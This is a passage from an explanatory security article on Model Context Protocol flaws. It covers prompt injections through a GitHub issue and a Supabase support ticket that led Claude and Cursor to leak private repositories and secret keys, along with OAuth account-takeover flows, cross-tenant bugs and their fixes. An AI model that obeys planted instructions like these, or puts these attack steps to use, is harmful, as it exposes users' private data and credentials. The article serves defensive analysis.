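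OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although by its own account the victim first copies a prompt from the attacker's website. OX also puts these cases under a heading about real-world exploitation, but it carried out the attacks itself as tests.

### OX's case against the SDK

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the design is at fault, because every official SDK works this way and every application built on one inherits the risk. The function carries no warning that it will run any command. Frameworks such as LangChain wrap the function and pass the values through unchanged, so a developer may never look at the function itself.

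OX asked Anthropic to make one of two changes. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them. Or the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option with a name such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. OX says a change to the SDKs would have protected millions of users at once. (It also sells a product that now detects this pattern in customers' code.)

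### The case for leaving it alone

Anthropic declined. According to OX, Anthropic considers stdio a secure default and input checking the developer's responsibility. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected", and that the rest is OX's account.

The fullest written defence comes from the MCP project, which Anthropic gave to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Its *Security Policy* states that a client and a server connected by stdio have to trust each other. A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, and the SDK's stdio connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to isolate the server has to do so separately.

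This is correct but incomplete. An SDK must be able to run programs to start a local server, but the policy's summary deals with what a client and server can do to each other. OX's complaint is about a third party who chooses the command.

The project had already dealt with one version of that problem. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed requiring applications that let users install a local server with one click to show the exact, complete command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user's approval. The rule is now part of the standard. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a harmful command and that attackers may disguise one.

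Showing Windsurf's users the new command before running it would have given them a chance to stop the attack. A confirmation screen would not have helped on LangFlow or Letta, where the attacker was the user and would have approved the command. Those services needed to refuse launch commands from users, or at least run them in isolation.

### Who has to validate the command

In Anthropic's view, the responsibility lies with each application that lets someone else influence the command. This is reasonable because the application can determine whether text came from the developer or a stranger, while the SDK can't. Most programming languages have a function that runs any command, and few people would call that a vulnerability in the language.

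OX wants the SDK to do some of the validation, but its own test of Flowise shows that a simple list of permitted programs would give little protection. Even `python`, the program in its example of proper use, will run any code it receives. A safe list has to specify the whole command, including its arguments, and let the user pick an entry without editing it. Only the application's developer knows which commands belong on that list.

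The application therefore has to do the validating, but OX has the better argument on whether the SDK should warn developers. Its proposed option wouldn't check anything, but any developer who typed `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` would learn what the function does. Programs that need to run arbitrary commands would need an extra line, and the change would break some code.

The wider guidance also leaves most of the security work to the people who build with MCP. TechInformed notes that, according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce its own principles on consent and tool safety. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that input validation is still necessary, but that there are gaps to close before anyone can use MCP with confidence in security-critical settings.

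Repairs have been slow when left to each application. LangFlow's maintainers took from 11 January to 18 March 2026 to acknowledge OX's report directly. Of the ten products OX listed in April, three had a patch, while OX marked six, including Windsurf, as only "reported" and one as having a warning.

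## Plugins with too much access: GitHub, Supabase and Asana

Checking a launch command or a file path works when the value itself is wrong, but in three cases from 2025 the harm came from how much the plugin could access. Researchers demonstrated attacks on GitHub's and Supabase's MCP servers in which every argument was well formed. Asana, which makes project management software, found a fault in its own MCP server that ordinary requests could trigger.

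### The GitHub issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub's official MCP server lets an AI assistant read and change a user's repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report from the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on a demonstration account that had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game.

1. The attacker files an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can.
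2. The account's owner asks Claude, which is connected to GitHub through the server, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude reads the attacker's issue, follows the instructions in it and fetches files from the private repositories.
4. Claude puts what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files. The pull request is in the public repository, so the attacker can read it.

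The pull request named private projects and disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes part of the planted issue, which reads like a fan's suggestion. After praise for the project and regret that its author isn't better known, it proposes a remedy that starts with reading the author's other repositories. Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss the attack, and the friendly tone may be part of the reason.

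The owner's question needed access to only one public repository. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked with the user's account, so its token also covered the private repositories. Rehberger had suspected in 2023 that Chat with Code was vulnerable to this kind of attack, in which one plugin both reads the hostile text and acts on it.

Claude Desktop, the application used in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. An attentive user could have refused when a question about a game's issues led to a request to read a private repository. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. Invariant Labs reports a successful demonstration but no success rate, and Anthropic has since replaced the model used, Claude 4 Opus, several times.

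### Keeping an agent in one repository

Invariant Labs doesn't consider this a flaw in the server's code and says GitHub can't fix it with a server patch. It recommends software around the agent that allows only one repository per session. The software checks each GitHub call before it runs and blocks it if the repository or its owner differs from those in earlier calls. Claude could then have read the planted issue but not opened a private repository afterwards.

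A token restricted to the public repository would also have stopped the attack, and GitHub offers tokens for selected repositories. Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces its session rule, considers token permissions too rigid. Its rule lets an agent work on any repository, but only one per session, so a programmer who has to change both a library and the program that uses it would need an exception. The rule also covers only GitHub calls, so a hostile web page could still lead the agent to read a private repository and send the contents out through another plugin.

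GitHub has since added protections that each cover part of the problem. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and blocking any it detects. This protects credentials but wouldn't stop other private data, such as a salary, from getting through.

That December, GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, which hides content in public repositories unless its author has permission to change the code. If an agent tries to read an issue from anyone else, the server returns an error. This would have stopped the demonstration at the third step. Lockdown mode is off unless the user adds a setting. Public projects accept issues largely to hear from strangers, so a maintainer who wants an agent to sort through bug reports can't use it.

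GitHub (2026) also made the server hide tools that the token's permissions don't cover. This helps when those permissions are already narrow. It would have made little difference here, because the attack needed only to read files, read issues and open a pull request. Those abilities are in the three groups of tools that GitHub enables by default.

### Supabase and row-level security

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, and its MCP server lets AI coding assistants run SQL on them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated that a support ticket could make a developer's assistant disclose secret records. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the central passages.

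The demonstration used an invented support system. According to Tansive, whose developer rebuilt the attack to test a defence, the system stored customers' messages in a table called `support_messages` and secret keys for other services in `integration_tokens`. The attacker submitted a message containing instructions for an AI assistant. Later, a developer asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. Cursor read the message, queried `integration_tokens` and added its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read.

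Both SQL statements were valid, and Cursor's database account had permission to run them. The database used row-level security to protect private records, but it didn't apply to that account.

Row-level security consists of policies, which are conditions that a row has to meet before a role (PostgreSQL's term for an account) can see or change it. A policy for support messages might look like this:

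```sql
CREATE POLICY own_messages ON support_messages
  FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = current_customer_id());
```

Here `current_customer_id()` stands for a function that identifies the customer making the request. If that customer requests every message in the table, PostgreSQL checks each row against the condition and returns only that customer's messages. The database applies the condition, so a badly written query can't omit it.

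Some roles, including Supabase's `service_role`, are exempt from row-level security. The `service_role` is meant for trusted code that has to work with everyone's data, and Cursor was connected through it. The table applies the roles described by Pomerium, a security vendor, to three sample rows.

| Row | Customer (`anon`) | Human support agent (`support`) | Developer's AI assistant (`service_role`) |
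|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the attacker's own ticket | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Message in another customer's ticket | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Secret key in `integration_tokens` | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

Listing tickets required only the support agent's access. If Cursor had connected with the `support` role, PostgreSQL would have rejected the query for the keys, no matter how thoroughly the ticket had misled the model.

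In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase denies that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. PostgreSQL did enforce its rules, but those rules exempt `service_role`, so they did not protect the secret keys. Supabase also says there had been no reported case of a customer's data leaking through MCP.

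### Why three capabilities are dangerous together

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. All three are common and useful in agents. When an agent has all of them, an attacker can use instructions in the untrusted text to make it send out the private data.

This kind of theft requires an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. An agent without private data has nothing secret to publish. If it can't send data out, a planted instruction may produce a strange answer for the agent's own user, but the attacker never receives that answer. Without untrusted text, an outsider cannot give the agent instructions.

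| Attack | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPilot and Zapier, 2023 | User's mailbox | Web page | Request to the attacker's web address |
| GitHub, 2025 | Private repositories | Issue | Pull request in a public repository |
| Supabase, 2025 | Table of secret keys | Support ticket | New message in the ticket |

The 2023 attack combined two plugins. Willison points out that the GitHub and Supabase servers can each supply all three capabilities alone, so someone who installs a single plugin from a reputable company may already have all three. The route by which data leaks can also be hard to recognise. Cursor only added a row to the company's own database, where the attacker could read it, and sent nothing to the attacker over the internet.

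The three capabilities account only for data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete records is dangerous even if it cannot send data out.

Supabase muddles the idea by restating the three capabilities "in technical terms" as a model that interprets instructions, automatic tool calls, and access to sensitive data. Almost every useful agent has those. The restatement omits untrusted text and a way to send data out, which obscures why Supabase's own read-only mode helps.

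### What Supabase's restrictions leave open

In read-only mode, the server runs SQL as a database user that can't write, and it disables the tools that make changes. This would have stopped the demonstration, because Cursor could not have copied the keys into the ticket. But Cursor could still have read the keys, and a second plugin that opens web pages or sends messages could be used to leak them. Supabase says that prompt injection remains its main concern even in this mode.

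A developer can also limit the server to one project. Without that limit, according to Supabase, the server can reach every project in the organisation. The limit keeps an attack on one application from spreading to others, but it wouldn't have helped much in the demonstration, where the tickets and keys were in the same database. Another setting turns off groups of tools, but that wouldn't have helped much either, because the attack used the SQL tool that the developer needed to list the tickets.

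Supabase recommends read-only mode and the project limit as defaults, but the basic server address in its setup instructions includes neither. These restrictions also don't narrow the underlying credential's permissions. For clients that need a manually created OAuth application, Supabase tells developers to grant write access to every available scope, because the server doesn't yet support finer ones. A developer who forgets the read-only setting therefore gives the agent full write access.

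The server also wraps query results in a warning to the model not to follow any instructions in them. Supabase tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with a second model to identify dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. This is its most reliable measure, because a test database of invented records contains no secrets to steal. Following this advice would also make the request in the demonstration impossible, because a test database doesn't contain the latest support tickets.

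### Why developers grant wide access

Supabase explains that many people who build applications with AI work alone, without a security team, and develop directly on the production database. A separate test database takes time, because someone has to fill it with invented or disguised records and keep its structure up to date. It can also cost money, because Supabase's feature for creating development branches requires a paid plan.

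Developers also rarely know, when they connect a plugin, everything they will later ask it to do. A token with narrow access eventually causes an error in the middle of a task, and the quickest fix is a token with broader access. GitHub recommends granting only the necessary scopes, using separate tokens for different projects and replacing tokens regularly. For a programmer with ten projects, that can mean creating, storing and replacing ten tokens. A broad token avoids these errors and causes no trouble until an attack, so until then the programmer notices only the extra work that narrow tokens require.

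That makes the default settings important, since many people will keep them. Vendors have a practical reason to narrow the defaults, because tool descriptions take up space in the text the model has to read. Supabase disables its file storage tools by default to reduce the number of tools. The agent loses some abilities as a result, although the token may still permit them.

### Asana's missing check between customers

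Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI assistants could search and manage customers' projects. On 4 June, the company discovered that the server could show one organization's data to users in another. Unlike the attacks on GitHub and Supabase, this exposure didn't require planted instructions, and an ordinary question to an assistant could have been enough to cause it.

SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter from a security training organization, attributes the flaw to incomplete access control. Users could see other customers' data, but only the types of data that their own permissions allowed. The public accounts don't explain the mistake in the code. A server shared by many customers has to check both that a user may read tasks and that the particular task belongs to the user's organization. Mailroom needed the same second check before it read `msg_48213`.

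According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. The exposed information could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files. The 1,000 are probably customers at risk rather than confirmed leaks, because UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server.

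Asana took the server offline and corrected the code, then notified customers on 16 June. It offered them logs to check for exposure and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. Asana brought the server back on 17 June with every connection reset, so customers who wanted to use it again had to reconnect.

Asana was less transparent than UpGuard's praise suggests. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status updates, shows that the company described the outage as "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Until then, customers did not know that they should check their assistants' answers for other companies' data.

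Asana found no sign that attackers had exploited the bug or that other users had viewed the exposed data. Users' reports alone would be weak evidence that nobody had viewed it, because an assistant could mix another company's tasks into a summary without revealing their source. SANS advises customers to review AI-generated summaries as well as logs.

The remedies for the other two cases would not have protected Asana's customers. The GitHub user could have supplied a token limited to the task, and a different database role would have restored Supabase's row-level security. Asana's own code lacked the necessary check, so only Asana could add it. A customer that gave its staff minimal permissions could still have had its data exposed through someone else's request. Asking users to approve each call would not have helped either, because the call looked normal.

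Asana now lets administrators on its highest tier choose which AI applications their staff can connect, but keeping each customer's data separate from other customers' still depends on Asana's code.

### Later failures on shared servers

Similar mistakes appeared in 2026 in n8n-MCP, a server for the automation program n8n. When several customers shared the server, each request was supposed to include the address and key of that customer's own n8n system. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45707* explains that if either was missing, the server silently used the operator's credentials. A customer could therefore run management commands on the operator's system. The server should have rejected these requests. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55608* describes a second flaw that could let a customer read or delete backups outside their own area. The developers fixed both flaws.

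*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host. The attacker used a flaw in an MCP server to read the session tokens of customers who had used the server. These tokens keep a user logged in, so a thief doesn't need the password. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects.

### An audit tool for over-privileged servers

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) introduced mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for risky abilities in an MCP server before anyone deploys it. Its static analysis searches the server's Python code and tool descriptions for signs of these abilities, such as a function that runs commands or opens a file for writing. Its dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container, sends it harmful arguments, and records which files, commands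 and network connections it uses. The program then calculates a risk score out of 100 and suggests restrictions, such as giving the server read-only access to a folder.

The researchers tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both of the Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it can't yet analyse. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine.

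Huang and colleagues also ran static analysis on MCPTox, a benchmark based on 45 real MCP servers, in which attackers hide instructions in tool descriptions. The analysis flagged 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. This figure is more informative than the 100% detection they report where the data contained signs of a capability, because the program searches for those signs.

The nine out of nine is limited evidence because the researchers included no harmless servers, so the test can't show how often the program would raise a false alarm. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from planted instructions to outdated packages. This suggests that the score reflected something the servers had in common, perhaps the way they start up, more than their faults.

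The risk levels also need adjusting. Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could automatically reject new code if the program rates it "critical", but nothing in their own tests was rated that high. The MCPTox benchmark consists of attacks, yet the program rated 92.3% of the MCPTox results low and the rest medium, so a company that followed the suggestion would have let them all through.

The program is still useful for detecting that a server can run commands or write files, which the server's documentation may not make clear. It can't determine whether the server's task needs those abilities. It would probably have missed the main fault in all three 2025 cases, because it doesn't check how many repositories a token covers, which database role a server uses, or whether a record belongs to the customer asking for it.

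## One-click account takeover through MCP servers: Square and a study of 119 servers

An audit of a server's tools can miss faults in the login that comes before any tool call. In July and August 2025, the security company Obsidian Security reported such faults to several well-known organisations that ran remote MCP servers, which AI applications reach over the internet. Anyone who had already connected to one of these servers could lose control of the linked account by clicking a single link. The vendors fixed the faults in late September. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* attributes them to the servers' position between two separate OAuth logins.

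### Why the server sits between two logins

An OAuth provider normally knows in advance which applications will ask for access. Before Mailroom could request a token from Dana's mail provider, its developer had to register it there with a name and a redirect address and receive a client ID. But MCP users can paste the address of any server into any AI application, so the developer of Dana's assistant may never have heard of Mailroom or registered with it.

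Dynamic client registration gets around this. The application sends its name and redirect address to the login service and immediately receives a client ID, usually without anyone checking who is asking. Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a post that this causes trouble for the people who run login services. Strangers can add entries to their database without limit, and one application can end up with hundreds of IDs because each installation registers separately. When Obsidian tested 660 login services, only 27 (4%) supported dynamic registration.

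A company with an ordinary login service therefore often makes its MCP server a go-between. The server can't simply accept the company's existing tokens, because MCP forbids a server to accept a token issued for another service. If Mailroom were a remote MCP server of this kind, Dana's login would go like this:

1. Dana's assistant registers with Mailroom and receives its own client ID.
2. The assistant sends Dana's browser to Mailroom's login page.
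3. Mailroom sends the browser on to the mail provider with Mailroom's client ID, which is the same for every user and every assistant. It adds a state value so that it can tell later which assistant is waiting.
4. Dana approves, and the provider sends an authorization code to Mailroom, which exchanges it for a token to her mailbox.
5. Mailroom creates a code of its own and sends it to the assistant's redirect address.
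6. The assistant exchanges that code for a Mailroom token. From then on it presents this token to Mailroom, and Mailroom uses the provider's token to do the work.

AskTheCode also had two layers of login in 2023. Unlike AskTheCode, Mailroom registers any client that requests it but uses a single identity with the provider for all of them, like the agent services that shared one registration with Dropbox. The provider therefore can't distinguish Dana's assistant from a program that an attacker registered a minute ago.

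### Consent that the provider remembers

Many providers ask a user to approve an app only once. After Dana approves Mailroom, her mail provider may skip the consent screen for later requests that carry Mailroom's client ID.

An attacker can exploit this by registering a client with Mailroom, with a redirect address on their own server, and sending Dana a link that starts a login for that client. Her browser goes to Mailroom and then to the mail provider, which returns a code without prompting her because she approved access for her own assistant some weeks ago. Mailroom then creates its own code and sends it to the attacker, even though Dana never approved the attacker's client.

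Mailroom can fix this by asking for consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the browser to the provider. The Model Context Protocol requires the consent screen to show the client's name, the access it requests and the redirect address. Users can't rely on the name alone, because whoever registers a client can call it "Claude". Obsidian found servers whose consent screens left out the name or the address, so users had no good reason to refuse.

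### Consent that the attacker gives

Obsidian then found a way around the new screen. The attacker starts the login in their own browser and approves their own client. Mailroom redirects the browser to the mail provider, where the attacker stops, copies the address and sends it to Dana. When she opens it, she skips Mailroom's screen and lands directly at the provider. The provider again relies on her earlier approval, and the code goes to the attacker.

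As in the session fixation attacks on integration platforms, one person starts the login and another finishes it. Mailroom can prevent this by using a cookie to tie the state value to the browser that gave consent. Dana's browser doesn't have the attacker's cookie, so the login fails.

Mailroom must also wait until the user clicks "Approve" before setting the cookie, as the Model Context Protocol requires. If it sets the cookie when the consent page loads, an attacker can prepare a request that skips that page.

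The fault also appeared in FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. Mondoo's vulnerability database describes the same attack through the library's GitHub login, in which the attacker consents, captures the GitHub address and gets a logged-in victim to open it. As with PluginLab, a mistake in shared code reached the servers of developers who used it.

### A cookie from a neighbouring site

The cookie check also has a weakness, because the cookie identifies a browser rather than a person. If an attacker can put their own cookie into Dana's browser, the state value and the cookie will match, since both came from the attacker.

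Browsers sometimes allow this. A site at one subdomain, such as `shop.example.com`, can set a cookie that the browser also sends to other sites under `example.com`. An attacker who gains control of a forgotten subdomain, or exploits a flaw to run a script on one, can plant a cookie for an MCP server under the same domain.

Obsidian demonstrated this with the MCP server of Wix, a website builder. The attack needed a victim whose earlier consent Wix still had on record and who had no current cookie from the server. Victims were likely to have no current cookie because it lasted only ten minutes. The attack also needed control of a Wix subdomain, which the researchers simulated by changing the settings on their own machine. They therefore proved the cookie's weakness, but not that an outsider could have exploited it at the time.

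The fix is a small change to the cookie's name. If the name begins with `__Host-`, browsers restrict the cookie to the exact host that set it, so a neighbouring subdomain can no longer supply one. On 25 November 2025, MCP's maintainers added explicit guidance on consent, state values and cookies to the protocol's security advice.

### The attack on Square's server

Square processes payments for businesses. Its MCP server gave AI applications tools to look up a merchant's data, process transactions and manage payment systems. The server had its own consent screen but did not check that the browser finishing a login was the one that had given consent.

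1. A merchant connects an AI application to Square's MCP server and approves the connection.
2. Later, an attacker registers a client with the server and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own site. The server accepts any address.
3. The attacker starts a login for this client and approves it on the server's consent screen.
4. The server redirects the attacker's browser to Square's main login service. The attacker copies that address without completing the login.
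5. The merchant clicks a link that leads there. Square's login service finds the earlier approval for the MCP server's shared client ID and asks nothing.
6. The MCP server receives Square's code, creates one of its own and sends it to the attacker's site.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the server's tools as the merchant.

One of those tools, `make_api_request`, could send requests to Square's systems in general. An attacker could use it to read the merchant's profile, transaction history and bank account details, along with anything else the merchant had allowed access to.

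Someone else had reported the problem before Obsidian did. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, which blocked step 2. But the server didn't apply the restriction to existing clients, so an attacker who had registered before the fix could continue from step 3. Square also needed to check the address at every login, or else delete the old registrations and make every application register again. Obsidian demonstrated the attack in a test and reports no theft from a real merchant.

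PKCE would not have helped because, as with Kesem AI, the attacker began the login. The attacker's client sent the hash of its own secret in step 3 and could produce the secret in step 7. Blanco (2026), in *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click*, makes the same point about phishing links for newly registered clients.

### A count of 7,973 servers

Obsidian described a few cases in detail. In May 2026, researchers at Fudan University and Central South University in China published a broader survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They took 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, which are search engines for devices and services on the internet. They sent each address an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. When they checked 100 of these by hand, all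 but one were MCP servers.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports a higher share without authentication in a later count, 53% of 8,774 remote servers in December 2026. The two counts drew on different collections of servers, so the difference doesn't show that authentication became less common.

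A server without authentication isn't always dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer relationship management system, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers reported it, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2025-61510.

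### What was wrong with the 119

For the rest of the study, the researchers tested OAuth logins on 119 servers. They connected through Microsoft's VS Code editor, recorded the traffic and ran a program that checked for nine types of flaw. The program detected some flaws directly from the traffic and tested for others by sending altered requests, for instance with a different redirect address. It raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each alert by hand and dismissed 54.

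All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

| What the server does wrong | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Registers a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| Allows a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
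| Accepts a client ID that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the AI application but omits it when logging in to the service behind | 12 |
| Trusts an altered redirect address inside the state value | 7 |
| Accepts the same authorization code more than once | 6 |
| Uses a missing or predictable state value | 3 |

An attacker couldn't necessarily have taken over accounts with one click on all 114 servers that registered any redirect address, because the victim still has to approve the attacker's client unless the provider skips the consent screen, as Square's did. A user who saw an unfamiliar redirect address might refuse, but 72 servers didn't show it. At least 67 of the 119 servers must therefore have both registered any address and hidden it from the user.

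Rejecting the request may not protect users either. According to Blanco, a flaw in the automation program n8n, catalogued in April 2026, sent the browser to the attacker's address even if the user refused. In the mailing list thread *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors* (December 2025), Aaron Parecki quoted existing OAuth guidance on a similar attack, in which an attacker registers a client and then sends a deliberately faulty request so that the login service itself forwards people to a phishing site.

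The weak form of PKCE in the table sends the secret instead of a hash, so anyone who sees the request has the secret. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers require the hash, which is sound advice against interception. They may overrate it in one of their cases, a server for editing documents that accepted both an unregistered redirect address and a login without PKCE. The attacker wrote the login link and removed PKCE from it. If the server had required PKCE, the attacker could probably have added their own hash, so the server needed to check the redirect address.

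Nine of the study's findings received CVE entries. Seven concern servers that registered any redirect address. The other two concern the exposed customer database and the document server.

### A redirect address that anyone could edit

Another server in the study managed databases, including their queries and changes to their structure. Like Square's, it sat between two logins and had to store the address where it would send its own authorization code after the second login. It put that redirect address in the state value, which travels through the user's browser.

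1. The attacker begins a login and gets the link that leads from the MCP server to the login service behind it.
2. The attacker decodes the state value in the link, replaces the redirect address with their own and encodes it again.
3. The victim opens the altered link and authorises the request on the genuine login page.
4. The login service returns the state value unchanged, as OAuth requires. The MCP server reads the altered address and sends the victim's authorization there.

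The encoding gave no protection because anyone can reverse it. A server can avoid the problem by keeping the address in its own records and putting a random reference in the state value, or by signing the value so it can detect changes. Of the 81 servers that stood between two logins, 40 encoded such details in the state value, and seven of those accepted an altered address.

Obsidian had found the same fault on a server whose owner it doesn't name. There, neither layer asked for consent, because the company had marked its own MCP server as trusted. An attacker only needed to edit the state value and send the link. The server's token also contained the victim's username and access key, so the attacker could directly access the systems behind the MCP server.

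### Whom the 119 represent

The researchers needed to register clients automatically, so they started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, fewer than half of the 2,428. Open registration was the most common flaw, as expected in a group selected for offering it. The study does not show that every MCP server has a faulty login.

They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out not to require a login, and seven that behaved abnormally. They couldn't test another 573, some because the servers had broken down and 316 because strict company access controls kept the researchers out. The results therefore exclude those 316 servers, which were probably among the better protected ones, and servers on private networks, which the two search engines can't reach.

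The 119 servers therefore represent public servers that let strangers register and complete a login. The result for that group is bad, and the group includes servers that can act in people's accounts on other services.

### How MCP's rules changed

MCP began as a way to connect an AI application to programs on the same computer, and its first version had no authorization rules. Dhamsania (2026) describes the later revisions in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

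| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None yet; each developer decides |
| March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers, with PKCE required and dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a token was issued for them |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become the preferred way to register |
| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated; clients must check which login service they are dealing with |

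The March 2025 revision of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) expressly allowed the arrangement that caused Square's trouble, in which a server acts as a login service towards the AI application and as an ordinary client towards another company's login service. The same revision recommended dynamic registration, which few existing login services supported. Companies that wanted to follow the recommendation without rebuilding their login had an obvious reason to put an MCP server between it and the AI application.

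Zhou and colleagues partly blame the speed of these changes. They suggest that many developers built only enough to let applications connect and left out the checks. That is plausible, but it excuses only some of the faults, because OAuth's rules on redirect addresses and single-use codes were years older than MCP.

### Client metadata documents

The replacement for dynamic registration is a client metadata document, a short file that an application's developer publishes on their own website. The file gives the application's name and its permitted redirect addresses, and its web address serves as the client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the checks:

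1. The application starts a login and gives the document's address as its client ID.
2. The login service fetches the document and confirms that the client ID written in it is exactly the address it came from.
3. The service confirms that the redirect address in the request is on the document's list.
4. It shows the user a consent page with the application's name, and continues only if the user approves.

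Suppose an attacker puts the client ID of Dana's assistant in a link but asks for the code to be sent to the attacker's address. The login fails because that address isn't in the document, and the attacker can't add it without control of the developer's website. The attacker can still publish a different document with their own address and a familiar name, but its client ID will contain the attacker's domain. A login service can show that domain to the user or refuse domains it doesn't trust.

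Publishing such a document would not have stopped the attack on Square if the server had accepted documents from any website. The attacker would have approved their own client and passed on the link as before. The larger benefit is that a company's main login service can deal with AI applications directly, because it no longer has to store a registration for every installation. Each application would then have its own identity with that service, and the shared client ID that made the attack possible would disappear. Obsidian expects companies to adopt this approach.

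A malicious program on Dana's computer can still impersonate her assistant, because desktop applications usually receive their codes at localhost, an address that means "this computer". The program can use the genuine document's address as its client ID, listen at the same local address as the assistant and collect the code. The consent page would show the assistant's name. MCP's maintainers propose that the developer's own server sign a short-lived statement vouching for the application, but this is optional. They also warn that a login service that fetches documents from addresses supplied by strangers has to guard against server-side request forgery.

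When Obsidian checked, only three of 78 MCP login services supported the documents. The July 2026 revision should speed up adoption. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that the four main development kits supported the revision on its first day. However, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keeps dynamic registration for login services that don't support the documents, and sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Servers with open registration may therefore stay online until at least mid-2027, and nothing forces their owners to update them then.

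### The flaw in the official Python kit

The attacks described so far involved a malicious client and a legitimate MCP server. But the security company Cycode reported a flaw in MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK) that could cause an application built with it to send its login credentials to a malicious server (The Hacker News, *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials*, 2026).

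An MCP client that needs to log in gets the details of the login service from the server. The affected versions of the kit did not always check these details. A malicious server could direct the client to the attacker's own login service, or publish details that named the genuine service but gave the attacker's address for the last step of the login. The client then sent the attacker its authorization code, its PKCE secret and its client secret, a long-lived password that identifies the application. With these, the attacker could get a token from the genuine service.

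PKCE failed here because the client disclosed its secret. The user was unlikely to notice, since the page they approved was the real one. Two of the kit's login components, meant for unattended programs, didn't involve a user. Cycode carried out the whole exchange in a test, and The Hacker News mentions no real attack.

The July 2026 revision contains rules against this. A client must store its credentials under the name of the login service that issued them and never use them with another. If a login service includes its name when it returns a code, the client must compare that name with the expected one before sending the code anywhere. Login services are only encouraged to include their names for now, but a later revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require it.

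Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the kit, released on 7 September, check the login service before using it. The upgrade has no effect on the two unattended components until the developer also specifies which service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so a developer could easily install the new version, see no message and assume the problem was fixed. Anyone whose application may have connected to an untrusted server also has to replace the client secret, because a stolen one keeps working after the upgrade.

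The official TypeScript kit had a comparable problem in October. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) lists five flaws, one of which let a server accept tokens issued for another service. MCP had required servers to check for such tokens since June 2025. For three of the five flaws, including the token flaw, developers again had to change their own code or settings after updating.

### The cost of fixed address lists

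Until metadata documents are common, a server can protect its users by accepting only redirect addresses on a fixed list. This stops attackers from registering their own addresses, but it also blocks legitimate applications that the server's owner hasn't approved.

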